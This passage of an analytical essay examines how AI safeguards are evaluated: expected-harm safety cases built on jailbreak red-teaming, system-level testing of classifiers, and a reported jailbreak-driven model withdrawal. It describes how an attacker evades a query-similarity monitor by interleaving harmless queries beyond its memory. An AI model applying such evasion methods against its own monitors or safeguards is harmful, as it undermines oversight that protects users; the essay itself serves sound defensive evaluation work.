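where $R_{\text{none}}$ uses the success probability without any assistant. (The printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ has $p_{\text{pre}}$ instead, evidently by mistake.)

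Here is an invented example with 100 attempts a year and safeguards that double the time a novice needs.

| Time a novice will spend | Attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded assistant | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 15 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.175 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

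If each success does $100 million of damage, the unguarded assistant adds $172.5 million in expected damage a year and the guarded one adds $17.5 million. With a threshold of $25 million, the developer should release the assistant only with its safeguards.

The worst-case number couldn't have supported that decision. Skilled testers might eventually get an answer to every request, which would make the attack success rate 100%, but the safeguards would still prevent most of the added harm because most novices give up before they succeed.

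### The assumption that matters most

Each step depends on at least one assumption.

| Step | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Writing the requests | They represent what novices would ask |
| Timing the red team | Testers are at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as novices |
| Adding time for bans | The developer doesn't overestimate how long a new account takes |
| Converting delay into a lower chance of success | Novices make the same requests in the same order, and the assistant affects risk only by saving time |
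| Converting success into harm | The number of attempts is fixed, attempts are independent, and nobody succeeds in under two weeks |
| Comparing harm with the threshold | The developer can react before a new jailbreak pushes harm above it |

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false but think all of them can be made conservative. They don't rank the assumptions by importance. In the invented example, the result is most sensitive to the delay. Halving the number of attempts, or the damage from each success, halves the added harm. Halving the delay roughly quadruples it, from $17.5 million to $69 million, if the chance of success rises evenly from zero at two weeks through the values in the table. With the shorter delay, the 80 novices who give up after a month each have a small chance of success instead of none.

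The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the red team finds jailbreaks at least as fast as novices do. A novice can also copy a jailbreak that someone more skilled has posted. Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and want testing to continue after release. They also suggest the developer buy any jailbreak on sale for less than a novice might pay.

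Estimates of attempts and damage may still cause larger errors, because no test of the assistant can correct them. In the example, the decision changes if the true product of attempts and damage is more than 1.43 times the estimate. A developer who published that ratio would show readers how little room for error there was.

Two of the assumptions can make the result too low. One is that novices keep using the assistant however much time the safeguards add. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time needed instead of doubling it, the formula would give an added harm of minus $12.5 million, as if the assistant prevented attacks. Real attackers would stop using the assistant and do no worse than without it. A developer can fix this by using the higher of the success probabilities with and without the assistant for each amount of time.

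A model in which AI only saves time assumes that the assistant doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or how much damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them AI increased the total risk. The increase came from all four factors in the models: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. These figures are tentative estimates, not observations, but they suggest that counting only the time saved leaves out part of the harm.

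Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, harm took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who always responded within one month would be in time. The developer has that long because the simulated novices need weeks or months to do harm. They concede that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that take only a few days. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public.

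The paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also warns that a developer who tries to compensate by making every estimate pessimistic may end up with false alarms and needless restrictions.

### Setting the threshold

The safety case follows five steps from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions.
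2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering or assessing it.
4. Plan regular retests.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

If developers state the requirement before they see the evidence, they can't as easily adjust it to fit the results. But these steps don't tell them how much evidence is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's introduction to Clymer and colleagues' paper, treats choosing a measure and threshold as the main remaining problem. The safety case supplies a measure, expected harm, but leaves the threshold $T$ to the developer.

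*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines Google DeepMind's own version of a safety case, in which a developer can argue either that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous or that its safeguards control the danger. Google's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also calls for a safety case and lists robustness to jailbreaks among the possible evidence, along with the likelihood and consequences of misuse. The framework therefore allows release decisions to take graded and risk-weighted results into account.

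It also lets Google consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less risk. As with severity scores for jailbreaks, one company's weak safeguards can make it easier for all the others to justify a release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for all kinds of misuse on expected harm, and applies the idea to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to set a numerical threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* likewise advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet. For now, expected harm is more useful for identifying which estimates a decision depends on than for making the decision automatically.

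### Testing the model or the system around it

Clymer and colleagues' red team attacks the assistant together with its filters, and the developer accounts for bans separately. Most tests of classifiers, by contrast, cover only the model. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that this is misleading because a deployed model is a small part of a larger system. An attacker usually has to gather information before fooling the model, and ordinary security measures can make that slow or conspicuous. Researchers let attackers skip this stage, then expect a defence to be nearly perfect without help from the rest of the system.

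Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a model that looks for hospital staff who read patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has obtained the model's parameters and knows some or all of the week's roughly 82,000 record accesses. They estimate that even the partly informed attacker needs to know about 25,000 of these, whereas a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140 in that week. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the model altogether. A hospital that rejected the model because of its white-box score might give up a useful safeguard over an attack that its staff could hardly carry out.

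Eykholt and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a simple monitor. They attacked two image classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and let each attack continue until it succeeded. They then added Blacklight, which raises an alarm if a query closely resembles one of the last 50. The Square attack in the table tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs, while PGD needs the model's gradients.

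| Training | Attack | Attacker's wins in 100 trials, no monitor | Attacker's wins in 100 trials, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 100 | 41 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 100 | 7 |
| Ordinary | Square | 100 | 24 |
| Adversarial | Square | 100 | 13 |

A patient attacker always defeated both classifiers when there was no monitor. Adversarial training made a large difference once the monitor was added, because the attacker needed more queries, which gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack. An operator who already had such a monitor might reasonably pay for adversarial training after seeing these results, but not after seeing only that every attack on the unmonitored model eventually succeeded.

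However, an attacker with the model's parameters can run PGD on their own machine, where the operator can't monitor the queries. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker without the parameters could also train a surrogate using harmless-looking queries and attack that.

The usual reply to their argument is that the surrounding layers must face adaptive attacks too. Feng and colleagues had already shown that attackers can adapt to monitors of this kind. Eykholt and colleagues tried a simple adaptation in which the attacker sends harmless pictures between attacking queries. With 35 harmless pictures between rounds, the PGD attack still succeeded in only 25 of 100 trials against the adversarially trained classifier. With a longer gap, it succeeded almost every time, because the monitor no longer held the earlier queries in memory.

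Eykholt and colleagues stress that the attacker has to guess the length of the monitor's memory, and that the extra queries take time or money. The added time and expense seem small here, though. PGD needed about seven rounds on average to fool this classifier, so the attacker would have to send only a little over 200 harmless pictures. A longer memory would make the attack slower or more expensive, but it might also produce more false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found none in more than 130,000 pictures and voice recordings, but these came from research datasets, not from real customers.

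A test should cover the whole system, and its attackers should know about every layer or have a realistic chance to learn about it. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for language models, calling for realistic attackers, clear product safety specifications and attention to the whole system. A developer could then publish results with and without each layer. Someone who buys access to the complete service needs the result for the whole system, while someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without the developer's filters needs the result for the model alone.

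### What happens in practice

A tier table helps only readers who know which attackers they face. Eykholt and colleagues cite four studies of industry practitioners, published between 2020 and 2023, as evidence that many are unaware of attacks on machine learning or unconcerned about them. They also cite the earliest, a Microsoft study by Kumar and colleagues, as showing concern in industry. Bieringer and colleagues (2022), another of the four, found that practitioners often had no clear idea of how such attacks work. The studies predate much of the current use of language models, so practitioners may know more now. But a buyer with as little understanding of attacks would struggle to choose the right row of a tier table, and might do better with a report that listed which product suits each kind of business.

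Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 after the US government acted on a single jailbreak. Government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government still imposed export controls three days after the release. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the government did so after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, and that nobody had used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

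Anthropic says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell which test results, if any, might have changed the decision. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the comparison with weaker models, the new filter or the government's own tests persuaded officials to lift the controls, or that a severity score played any part. It complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

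A severity scale could fill that gap only if each level led to a particular action. In the same post, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. If a government made a similar commitment, such as restricting a model only above a certain level, developers would know in advance which findings could take a product off the market, but they would also have a stronger reason to argue for low grades.

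Graded judgements already affect the more routine decision of which requests Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It aims to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing it to find many of those they can. The capability-gain score for jailbreaks depends on the same comparison with other models, so a mistake in that comparison would affect both. However, this rule grades the possible harm from a request, not how well the safeguards withstand different attackers.

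Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Eykholt and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with graded reports. An experiment could test this by asking buyers to choose between pairs of systems. Each buyer would get the same test results in one of three forms, chosen at random: a worst-case number, a tier table, or an expected loss with its assumptions. The researchers would then simulate attacks on the systems and count how often each group chose the system with lower losses. If 60% of buyers chose correctly with the worst-case number and 75% with the tier table, groups of about 150 buyers each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

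If the simulated attackers matched the weights in the expected-loss report, buyers with that report would have an unfair advantage. The experiment should therefore include cases where the weights are badly wrong, since a company that relies on them in practice may not discover the error until after an attack.
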